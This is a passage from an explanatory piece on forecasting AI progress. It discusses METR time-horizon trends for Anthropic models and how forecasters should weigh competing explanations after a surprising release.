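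The 80% horizon is more informative because METR has many tasks of the relevant length. It rose from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes for the early version, or 1.4 doublings. With 2.86 doublings, it would have reached 8 hours 30 minutes. On the index, Anthropic's next record-setting model should have gained about 7 points in June at three times the old pace, but Mythos 5 gained 2.4.

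### Forecasts that the pace would fade

Other forecasters expected the fast growth since 2024 to end. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had written that training models to act as agents might be a one-time boost, and that growth would slow once developers had made the easy gains. They thought it more likely that such training would raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level. The January 2026 forecast based on reinforcement learning's growing share of compute predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. Another forecaster, who wrote *Over eight months of progress in two*, had also suggested a return to doubling times of six or seven months, but by the spring thought this increasingly unlikely.

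METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, which is evidence so far against a slowdown in 2026. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up this year, with progress becoming only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. The public index doesn't show a slowdown in the first half of 2026 either.

The reasoning behind the forecast could still be right. Gains from scaling up reinforcement learning may have started to run out while help from AI more than made up for the loss. The forecast also covers 2027 and companies such as Google DeepMind, whose trend has stayed steady. A forecaster who predicts that one source of progress will fade should also say what might replace it, because a replacement can make the forecast of the overall pace wrong even if the explanation is correct.

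### How far to move a forecast after a surprise

A change in measurement can move a forecast even when AI hasn't changed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. One reason was new models, and another was the switch to METR's new tasks, which made the trend steeper for the same models. A forecaster should estimate these two effects separately.

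After one surprising release, it is usually best to raise the level of the forecast and leave the slope almost unchanged, because an error in the slope distorts long-range forecasts far more than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, at the old pace, a model with o1's horizon of 39 minutes was about 4.8 years away from a one-month horizon. Halving the starting horizon adds only 0.6 years to that, while a doubling time twice as long adds another 4.8.

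Cotra's revised forecast combined a higher starting point with faster growth. Opus 4.6's horizon was 0.9 doublings above her earlier path, and carrying that surplus forward raises her December forecast from 24 hours to about 45. To reach 100 hours, she also had to assume that horizons would double every 107 days instead of every 173. She had other evidence for faster growth, including the trend since 2024, but Opus 4.6 alone would have justified only the increase to 45 hours. Even that increase may be too large if the score is noisy, because some of the surplus is then likely to disappear at the next release.

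The second release has to come late enough for its score to distinguish between two explanations. Anthropic's scores in mid-2026 had a standard error of about 2 points, so the scores predicted by the two explanations need to differ by about 4 points. Growth at 4.3 times the old pace moves that far from the old slope in about a month, but growth at 1.86 times the old pace takes about four months. The second release should also be another record-setting model. Someone who must decide on safety measures before that release may have to prepare for the faster path.

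While waiting, a forecaster can give each explanation a weight. Suppose that after Mythos Preview an analyst put 60% on a jump followed by the old pace, 30% on a lasting pace 1.86 times as fast, and 10% on 4.3 times. The weighted forecast for the gain by 9 June was 0.6 × 2.3 + 0.3 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 10, or 3.7 points. Mythos 5 gained 2.4. The analyst then multiplies each weight by how well that explanation predicted the result, here using a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and rescales the products so that they add up to 100%:

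| Explanation | Weight in April | Predicted gain | Fit to a gain of 2.4 | Weight in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then the old pace | 60% | 2.3 | 1.00 | 77% |
| 1.86 times the old pace | 30% | 4.4 | 0.61 | 23% |
| 4.3 times the old pace | 10% | 10 | under 0.001 | under 1% |

The starting weights are only illustrative, but any reasonable choice would nearly eliminate the most extreme explanation and leave the milder acceleration plausible. The milder acceleration had a probability of 23%, and METR's estimate in November turned out to be close to what it predicted.

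A forecaster who combines an old and a new slope should average the growth rates, not the doubling times. METR's two trends from March 2025 have doubling times of 212 and 104 days, or 1.72 and 3.51 doublings a year. With equal weights, the rates average 2.62 doublings a year, or one every 140 days, whereas averaging the doubling times gives 158 days. The 140-day trend would have predicted 229 minutes for Opus 4.5, so the model would have been a month and a half early instead of seven months. The forecast should still show the two paths separately, because over several years they lead to very different dates and the average may match neither.
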